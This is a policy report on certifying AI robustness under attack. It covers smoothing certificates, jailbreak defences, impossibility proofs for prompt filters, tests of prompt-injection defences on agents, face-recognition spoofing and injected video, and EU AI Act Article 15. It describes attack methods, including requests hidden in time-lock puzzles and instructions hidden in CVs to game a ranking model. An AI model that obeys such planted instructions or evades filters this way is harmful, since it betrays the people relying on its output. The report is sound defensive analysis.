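Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% at the first of these settings to 44% at the last. Taking more copies is a poor substitute for adding noise. Doubling the radius in the stop-sign example with the same noise would take nearly two million copies, all given the same label.

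The guarantee also does not extend beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. A sticker that shifts a thousand pixel values by 100 steps each makes a change of size 12.4, more than ten times the certified radius in the example. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can be certified. Talluri nonetheless suggests certified radii as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, and they may be good evidence when the threat is narrowly specified.

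### Why chatbots have no such certificate

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the Gaussian noise used in randomised smoothing is not well defined for text, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by tiny amounts.

SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. This assumption rarely held in the experiments for *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), where attack success rates declined gradually as more characters changed rather than dropping to zero. The paper offers a probabilistic certificate based on how known attacks behave, but attackers can always use an attack that isn't yet known.

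Chatbot outputs are also hard to certify. A chatbot can word a harmless answer in many ways, so a certificate that counts every change of wording as a failure is useless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by certifying that a limited amount of poisoned training data cannot produce particular harmful outputs. For open-ended requests, someone would first have to define "harmful" mathematically, and no certificate that does this is generally accepted.

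### Can any filter be perfect?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some language models no efficient filter can recognise all harmful prompts. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to seal but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. The attacker seals a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt, and the filter misses it because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to open the puzzle.

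The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which many cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The second assumption is realistic, since companies want filters that cost little to run. But the model in the proof is built to solve such puzzles and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

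A companion result covers filters on a model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

Attacks could still become harder despite these results. The theorems prove that some model exists for which filtering fails, but they don't show how hard it is to find a working prompt for the model a company actually sells. The theoretical result cited by NIST, that any possible behaviour has some prompt that triggers it, has the same limitation. A company can also use a slower filter, inspect the model's internal activity or ban an account after repeated attempts, all of which may make an attack too difficult for most people. The proofs are therefore a good reason to reject a claim of perfect filtering, but not to give up on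 filters.

### Defences that have held so far

The defences with the best record under adaptive attack restrict what a system can do, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine set-ups meant to keep a model from leaking secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is the easy case in Ball and colleagues' terms, because the developer knows the secret.

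For AI agents, the equivalent is a set of fixed rules about which actions are allowed. CaMeL, for example, settles the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type because the team's attacks could not succeed on most of the chosen tasks. They also warn that such defences suit only some tasks. Several members of the team had helped to design CaMeL, so an outside test would be more convincing.

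Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a similar system, Progent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one hand-written attack template, and say that a stronger attack might succeed.

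*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern within a single system. No adaptive attacker got an unauthorised action approved, as expected from a proof, but the part of the defence that relied on the model's judgement weakened modestly under attack.

Rules about actions do little against jailbreaks, because the harm lies in the text itself. The main candidate defences against them are safety classifiers, and companies have tested some of these by offering bounties to outsiders.

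### Reading a low success rate

A low attack success rate can depend on which model runs the attack and how many queries it is allowed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios, using teams of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for a prompt injection that worked. When the agents ran on three weaker Gemini models, with 150 queries per scenario, none of the attacks succeeded. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, 13% succeeded, and with up to 320 queries, 34% did.

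So 0%, 13% and 34% are all correct attack success rates for the same model. The product in use may do better, because Google's external defences were off and the attackers' goals were harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. A regulator could infer from the 0% that attackers with older tools and modest budgets will mostly fail, which is useful if those are the attackers who matter. But the 0% does not show that the model is safe from a better attacker, or safer than a rival that faced a different test. A high rate is easier to interpret, because a stronger attacker should do at least as well.

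A high rate is not always a reason to refuse approval, either. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most businesses face too few attacks to justify a robust model that makes more everyday mistakes. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. If every mistake costs the same, a robust replacement is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. But the conclusion depends heavily on the costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, it would be worth giving up almost half the model's accuracy under the same formula.

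A report needs to disclose several things before its attack success rate can support any of these judgements. The first two and much of the third follow from the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing rates.

- **Success:** what counted as a successful attack, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong.
- **Goals:** which harmful requests or actions the testers chose, and why these represent the harm the regulator cares about.
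- **Attacker:** what the attackers knew about the defence, how skilled they were or which model they used, and whether they developed the attacks on this system or borrowed them from another.
- **Attempts:** how many tries each goal received. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Treating the attempts as independent would have predicted 99% after a hundred, so testers have to measure the later figures and cannot calculate them from the first.
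- **Cost and benefit of the defence:** the success rate with the defence switched off, the false positive rate, and how many ordinary tasks the system still completes.
- **Version and date:** which model and safeguards the testers attacked, and when.

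## Certifying face recognition against masks, photos and injected video

Laboratories that test face recognition already report much of this, and certification schemes use the results to pass or fail products. One common product lets a bank's customers open an account from home by photographing a passport and taking a selfie. The software decides whether the two faces match. More accurate matching does not stop a fraudster who holds up a good photograph of the passport's owner, because the faces do match. The software also has to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera.

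### Fooling the camera or bypassing it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a mask. The defence is presentation attack detection, often called liveness checking. Some products only examine the picture, some prompt the user to blink or turn their head, and some use extra hardware such as infrared lighting.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds recorded or computer-generated video straight into the software. The video has no paper edges or tablet frame to give it away. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts in the European Association for Biometrics warn that presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who finds a way to inject video can repeat the attack in volume.

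### Why the worst attack counts

The international standard for testing liveness checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines two error rates, the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for genuine users and the share of genuine attempts that it mistakes for attacks (a false positive rate). Detectors typically produce a score, and the owner chooses the threshold at which the software refuses someone. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but turns away more genuine users, so the two rates are informative only if the tester measures both at the same threshold.

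The tester calculates the attack error rate separately for each attack type, meaning all the fakes made to one recipe. The standard also uses the idea of attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The summary figure for a given level of attack potential is the rate for the most successful type:

$$E_{\text{level}}=\max_{i}\ \frac{a_i}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of attacks of type $i$ that the tester made at that level, and $a_i$ is the number that the detector let through.

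An example in the standard shows what an average would hide. A tester tries ten attack types 100 times each on two systems:

| Share of attacks that get through | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of types 1 to 9 | 0% | 15% |
| Type 10 | 100% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 15% |
| Worst type | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but anyone who learns about type 10 can get past it every time. Suppose an attacker has five tries. One who knows nothing about the systems and picks five different types at random has a 50% chance against System 1 and, if the tries are independent, a 56% chance against System 2. For an attacker who knows about type 10, the chances are 100% and 56%. The average is a reasonable guide to the first attacker, but it says little about the second, and there may be many of the second kind once somebody posts the recipe online. (If something else rules out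 type 10, such as a guard who would notice a mask, System 1 is the better choice.)

ISO/IEC also warn against reading too much into these rates. By varying the material, thickness and moisture of a fake fingerprint, a tester could define tens of thousands of attack types, so it may be impossible to find a representative set of them. A more skilled tester may get a higher success rate from the same recipe for a fake, and one laboratory may be unable to reproduce another's figures.

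### FIDO's pass limits

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, sets numerical limits on these rates. It certifies biometric components that people use to log in with their own devices, and software that compares a selfie with an identity document. Laboratories that the Alliance has accredited do the testing. The rules, in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), sort attacks into three levels of effort:

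| Level | Attacker | Examples for faces | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise, ordinary equipment | Printed photo, photo on a phone, cheap deepfake made from one photo | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | Paper mask, video on a screen, cheap deepfake made from several photos or a video | 8 |
| C | More than a week, experts, custom equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, more sophisticated deepfake | None |

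The laboratory recruits 15 people, makes a fake of each person for each of the 14 attack types, and tries every fake ten times. That makes 150 attacks per type and 2,100 in all. A login component must let through no more than 7% of the attacks of any type (10 of 150) to earn the higher grades, and no more than 15% (22 of 150) to earn the lower ones. Software for remote identity checks must meet the 7% limit for every type and a 4% limit overall (84 of 2,100).

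The overall 4% limit would be a poor test by itself. A product could meet it while letting through 84 of the 150 attacks of one type (56%), if it stopped every attack of the other 13 types.

Products must also reject fewer than 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the grade. The vendor fixes the threshold for the test, so it can't use a strict setting for fakes and a lenient one for genuine users.

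Draft limits from January 2018 would have allowed a rate of almost 50% for some attack types, as long as most types stayed below 20%. The Alliance changed the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% grade a year later.

Even a 7% success rate is high if the attacker can try again. The Alliance requires remote identity software to stop after five attempts, and laboratories switch this limit off for testing. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in five attempts 30% of the time. At 15% per attempt, this would rise to 56%. These odds may be acceptable for a phone, which the attacker must first obtain, but they are less acceptable for a bank that opens accounts remotely.

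The test also accounts for statistical uncertainty only in the results for genuine users, where the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to fall below the limit. For attacks, the laboratory just compares the observed rate with the limit. A product that lets through 10 of 150 attacks could have a true rate of about 11% (the 95% upper bound), and possibly higher because the 150 attacks use only 15 separate fakes. The Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance.

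Other schemes assume different attackers and set different limits. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, by the testing company iBeta, describes the company's own Level 2 test. Testers could spend up to $300 on materials for each of five attack types, and a product failed if more than 1% of 750 presentations got through. Typical fakes included silicone masks, which FIDO places in Level C, a level it does not test. The ISO/IEC standard does not include such levels, although VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* notes that vendors' materials and tenders often treat them as if they were part of it. A buyer therefore needs to know which scheme a "Level 2" product passed.

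### NIST's 2023 evaluation

NIST has compared detectors but has not set a pass limit. Its evaluation was part of the programme called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until July 2023, which the CSET workshop had cited as a model for testing AI. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms worked only from stored photos and videos, with no special sensors and no instructions to the user. The evaluation did not cover injection attacks.

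All the attacks were publicly documented, but NIST did not intend to disclose which ones it was using, so that developers would not tune their software to them. Afterwards it named only those that several developers detected well. These were the best results for photos of people trying to impersonate someone else:

| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are rejected | Genuine images rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
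|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the frame | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these. One from the company ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photo and screen attacks but missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks. An average across attack types would also have depended on how many pictures NIST had of each, since there were 4,573 of type 7 and only 207 of silicone masks. Zooming in raised every algorithm's error rates, which suggests that they had partly relied on the frame or the attacker's hands being visible.

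Detection was even harder when the person only wanted to avoid recognition, as a banned gambler might at a casino. The best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks in that test. But combining the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation.

The US Department of Homeland Security later tested complete systems in a more realistic setting, where they could reject at most 3% of genuine users. It kept the vendors anonymous, but Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D identified its own product as one that detected every attack. The tests differed from NIST's, so this result doesn't show how much the company had improved since the NIST evaluation.

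### Standards for injected video

FIDO's rules for remote identity checks require the vendor to document its protections against injection and the laboratory to check that document, but the laboratory doesn't have to attempt an injection. The European standards body CEN filled part of this gap with *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), or CEN/TS 18099, which gives guidance on planning injection tests. Biometric Update reports that it was still the only formal specification in operation in July 2026. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) excludes presentation attacks from its scope, so a product that passes could still accept a mask.

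The CEN test also measures how often a product rejects genuine users, but the limit is loose. iProov (2026), a vendor whose product passed, reports that the limit is 15% and that its own product rejected 1.3%. A product could reject about one genuine user in seven and stay within the limit, and that strictness could help it block more attacks.

iBeta began testing against the European specification in June 2026. An international successor to that specification, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development, with publication planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The group drafting it includes experts in both biometrics and computer security. As Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) explains, biometrics testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while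 security testers ask whether they got in. The security testers' approach probably suits injection better, because an attacker can automate a method that works.

Some identity rules already require protection against injection attacks, separately from the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk biometrics. The European standard ETSI 119 461, which covers remote and face-to-face identification, requires injection testing and documented evidence. In the United States, the digital identity guidelines NIST 800-63-4 require injection attack detection in relevant contexts, according to SecurityBrief. A requirement to detect attacks does not by itself require a particular certificate, and a FIDO certificate alone would be weak evidence of resistance to injection.

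### What a certificate is worth

Vendors can prepare for the FIDO test because the laboratory must give them the recipes well in advance. This includes the recipes for the four of the 14 attack types that must be tailored to the product's technology. The retest of chatbot defences by Nasr and colleagues showed that success against familiar attacks can reveal little about performance against new ones, and NIST's undisclosed attacks were a better test of the latter. Still, a vendor that learns to stop the fakes in the recipes makes its product safer against attacks that cost little and need little skill, so the certificate is useful as evidence of a minimum standard.

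Generated video quickly makes that minimum outdated. FIDO added deepfakes to its tests in 2023, and placed the more sophisticated ones in Level C because they took expert work. Once a cheap app can produce the same video in minutes, the attack belongs in Level A. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise the levels as knowledge of attacks spreads, but a product that passed two years earlier won't have been tested against the new attacks. Some defences may stay effective for longer. For example, a product can shine a random sequence of colours on the user's face, which forces an attacker to generate matching video on the spot. This mainly hinders less sophisticated attackers, and will become less effective as video generation gets faster.

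Software updates cause a similar problem. ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes to hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. iBeta's Level 2 test took six to eight weeks, so a vendor that updated its product every month could never finish testing one version before releasing the next. One compromise would be to require a full test when the detector or its threshold changes, and to repeat only the most successful earlier attacks after smaller updates.

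### Why numerical limits are workable here

Face recognition software has the narrow task of deciding whether the person at the camera is live and is who they claim to be. Failure is also clear, because if a tester holds up a photograph of somebody else and the software accepts it, the attack has succeeded. Nobody has to judge whether the output was harmful enough to count.

Testers can't list every possible attack, but they can sort physical fakes by how they are made, what they cost and how much skill they require. A certification scheme can then choose 14 types, count the successful attacks and state what sort of attacker those types represent. The cap on attempts also lets a bank convert an error rate into a chance of fraud per account.

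Injection makes the cap less useful, because an attacker who has used up five attempts on one account can move on to the next. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who automated five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would get into about 300 of them.

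## The robustness requirement of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more kinds of product than a face recognition scheme does, and it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others do one of the sensitive jobs on a list called Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing students. (A bank's selfie check is not on the list, because the Act leaves out software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be.)

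Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attack, but no company has to comply with it yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

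### What Article 15 requires

The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces, has five paragraphs:

1. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout its life cycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
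3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider (the company that markets it) must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.
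5. The system must be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

Paragraph 5 does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection, although its list is open-ended. It also refers to "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits someone who plants instructions in a document better than it fits a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot.

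Paragraph 2 is the closest the article comes to a commitment to numbers, but the commitment is weak because the Commission only has to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, with no deadline. The paragraph covers accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics" but doesn't mention cybersecurity. This omission matters because the Act treats cybersecurity separately from robustness.

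### Fog and forgery

On Nolte and colleagues' reading, a camera that fails in fog has a "robustness" problem under paragraph 4, and one that fails because of a forged sticker has a "cybersecurity" problem under paragraph 5. Benchmarks for "robustness" could therefore satisfy paragraph 2 without including any attacks.

The required levels also differ. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general rule, which paragraph 4 tightens to "as resilient as possible" for accidents. Against attacks, the system need only be "resilient". They suggest the lower standard is fair because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own faults.

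The difference may be small in practice. Other articles allow acceptable risks to remain after reasonable precautions, and require providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. So a provider doesn't need a level of resistance that nobody knows how to achieve, but a defence that was good enough in 2027 may no longer be in 2029.

The word "consistently" causes another problem. Researchers often measure consistency as the variance of a score over time, so a system that attackers break 90% of the time, every month, counts as highly consistent. A consistency requirement is therefore useful only once somebody has set a minimum level of robustness.

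Nolte and colleagues also argue that the provider must assess each component of the system separately and combine the results. This would help locate a weakness, but safeguards often share weaknesses, so the provider would still need to attack the complete system.

A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Omnibus restates a similar rule for products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. Both rules apply only as far as the certificate or declaration covers Article 15's requirements. An authority should check this coverage, because good password rules and prompt software updates do not stop adversarial examples.

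### One system's route to the market

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications with a language model. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs for the model to rank them first, which is a form of prompt injection. The company tests the software with 400 doctored CVs, and the software wrongly shortlists 12 of them (3%).

**Risk management.** The company has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a vacancy attracts 1,000 applicants and 2% of them try the trick, 20 attempts at a 3% success rate produce an average of 0.6 undeserved places per vacancy. The company adds a filter that strips out hidden text and tests the system again. The success rate falls to 0.5%, or one undeserved place for every ten vacancies. The company then has to check how many honest applicants with unusual formatting the filter harms.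 The Act doesn't set an acceptable rate, so the company has to decide whether one in ten is low enough.

If the company bought the language model from another company, it may need help with these tests. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give.

The company records its metrics, security measures and signed, dated test reports in the technical documentation. It must tell employers in the instructions what level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested for, although only accuracy needs a declared metric.

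A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the law's requirements before sale. For recruitment software, the company does this itself by reviewing its own documents and processes, and no outsider has to test the software with doctored CVs. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as those that identify people in a crowd or infer their emotions, can require an outside assessor (a "notified body"). A biometric provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance once the EU has officially cited them. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the standards are late, more biometric systems will therefore need outside checks, while providers of other Annex III systems, such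 as recruitment software, will still assess their own.

AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure for the product. If that procedure lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

**Monitoring.** After sale, the company must follow a written plan for collecting evidence of how the system performs. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

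**Incident reporting.** If the company finds through monitoring that a new version of the trick works 30% of the time, it may not have to report it. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which it defines by their harm: death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report one, and less in the most serious cases. Undeserved places on a shortlist probably don't qualify, but they might if the attack pushed women down the ranking, because that could breach discrimination law. An authority that relies on incident reports will therefore learn about weaknesses mostly after they have caused harm.

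**Correction and withdrawal.** A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies with the Act must repair the software, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A national authority can order the same, usually with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, breaches of the provider's obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

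To order a withdrawal, though, the authority would have to show that a 30% attack success rate is not "appropriate". The company could reply that no rival does better. The strongest evidence against the company may be its own file, if it recorded there that it considered 0.5% acceptable and 3% too high.

If a company puts the software on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only once it makes a significant change to the design. Selling one copy before that date is enough to cover later copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule spares companies from redesigning products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to leave weaknesses unfixed. Retraining a model to resist a new attack could count as a significant change, so a company might take on obligations that it would have avoided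 by ignoring the attack.

### The standards are late

The Commission originally asked for standards by 30 April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies responsible, announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, by July 2026 they had published the standard on quality management but were still developing those on cybersecurity, risk management and conformity assessment. The draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment in May.

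CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out in the same month, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Under the draft, the provider would describe the system's circumstances and identify its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. For each attack named in Article 15, the provider would then choose measures to prevent the attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and limit the damage. A chapter on testing covers what the tester should assume about the attacker's knowledge, when to test again during the system's life, and red-teaming.

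The draft fills some of the gaps that Nolte and colleagues found. It defines "model flaw" as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits. It covers organisational measures, which paragraph 5 omits. It also defines prompt injection, whether the attacker types the instructions or hides them in a document, so the recruitment company would know that it has to guard against doctored CVs.

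According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but these are unlikely to include pass marks for particular products. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page in the contents list, and the standard has to cover everything from recruitment software to medical devices. Under the draft, a provider can also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible when the best defences keep changing, but an authority then has to judge the justification.

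The companion standard on robustness is further behind. An early version covered accuracy and robustness together, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, lists 6 January 2026 as the end of a comment stage. The work has since restarted in two parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the robustness part, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy part. This leaves about 16 months to write, approve and officially cite a robustness standard before the first deadline.

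If the standards miss the deadline, providers will still have to comply, using their own interpretation of "appropriate". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding robustness guide for use until the harmonised standards arrive. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), an international draft on statistical testing, could also help, but it covers only neural networks.

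### Different tests for different products

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single general standard can't solve the problem, because what must stay stable, and under which changes, depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

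The choice of metric also depends on the use. A video filter for children should let through very few harmful videos, even if it blocks many good ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms. A robustness test that measured only overall accuracy could miss the error that matters in each case. Nolte and colleagues worry that a company could choose the accuracy metric under which its system looks most robust.

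Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose a layered approach. General standards would set principles and vocabulary, and standards for particular fields would list the relevant risks and recommend tests. A regularly updated repository would hold benchmarks and good practice, and companies could propose new methods for it.

This would help the recruitment company, which could look up how others test for doctored CVs. But a repository built partly by the companies under test could fill up with tests their products already pass. Published attacks also become outdated quickly, as the retest of twelve chatbot defences showed. The repository would therefore need outsiders whose job is to add attacks that work.

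### A certificate with a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a number, and they separate the political part of choosing it from the technical part of checking it. A public authority first sets $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and $\varepsilon$, the range of input changes that the system must handle. The developer then measures the system without needing to see inside the model:

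1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies within the range $\varepsilon$.
2. For each copy, record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often a random change would push a wrong answer above a set level of confidence.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, average the estimates and add a margin for sampling error.

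The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average. If $n$ independent inputs give an average failure probability of $\hat p$, the true average is, with confidence $1-\alpha$, no higher than

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The system passes if this figure is at most $\delta$. Suppose the authority allows a failure rate of 1% and wants 99% confidence ($\alpha=0.01$), and the developer measures 0.2%. The margin can then be at most 0.8 percentage points, which takes about 36,000 inputs, a realistic number for a test. Anyone with the same system and the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ could repeat the test and, if the certificate was wrong, show that it was. This is hard to do with a file that only describes the company's processes.

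The method becomes impractical when the permitted failure probability is very small. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic emergency brake and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, though they report no measured results. Even if $\hat p$ were zero, the formula would require about $2.3\times10^{18}$ inputs to certify a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. At a million inputs a second, the test would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative. Counting failures directly would require only about 4.6 billion independent trials, provided none failed. Either test would measure failures per input, so applying the aviation limit would still require converting that rate into failures per hour.

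Another weak point is the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve, which they don't always do. Levy and Perl report that in tests of language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44% robust against a true figure of 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is 5%, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

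Levy and Perl state that the method measures random failures and does not cover deliberate attacks, which is its most important limitation for Article 15. If one altered copy in a million fooled a system, the system would easily meet a limit of one in 100,000. But an attacker who could try 1,000 random copies a second on a stolen or similar model would find one that works in about 17 minutes on average, and a guided search would probably be faster.

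The brake example's risk calculation has the same problem. Levy and Perl multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs. If glare affects 1% of driving and makes the brake fail 1% of the time, it contributes 0.01% to the total failure rate. But an attacker with a lamp decides when there is glare, so the 1% figure for how often glare occurs no longer applies.

The certificate could therefore support a claim under paragraph 4, on accidents, but not under paragraph 5, on attacks. Randomised smoothing, unlike this certificate, does cover the worst small change. For attacks, an authority could keep the useful half of the proposal, that somebody publicly sets the pass mark before the test, and replace the random changes with a skilled attacker on a stated budget.

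### What an auditor would ask

Somebody has to judge whether the evidence meets the pass mark, whatever that mark is. In October 2026 Owotogbe and colleagues published 44 requirements for robustness audits. They drew 43 of these from 74 earlier publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The remaining requirement, which concerns components from outside suppliers, came from the practitioners' comments. For example, the supplier of the recruitment company's language model could update it and make all the earlier tests out of date.

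Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish testing a system, which shows how it behaved under certain conditions, from auditing it, which means judging whether all the evidence supports the company's claim. An auditor's conclusion depends on what they can access. Some auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, while others can inspect the model's parameters or the company's code, data and internal results. An auditor limited to inputs and outputs might never learn that the company had tested ten versions of a filter and reported only the best.

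The survey found that practitioners consider the requirements relevant. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is not known whether audits based on them find more weaknesses. The requirements also don't include a pass mark, so others have to set one.

### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

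Jailbreaks are clearly relevant because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the Act's explanatory text lists the "circumvention of safety measures" and theft of the model among the threats to consider. They also note that Article 55 has no counterpart to the requirement of robustness to accidents. "Adequate" probably does not mean less than "appropriate", since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both.

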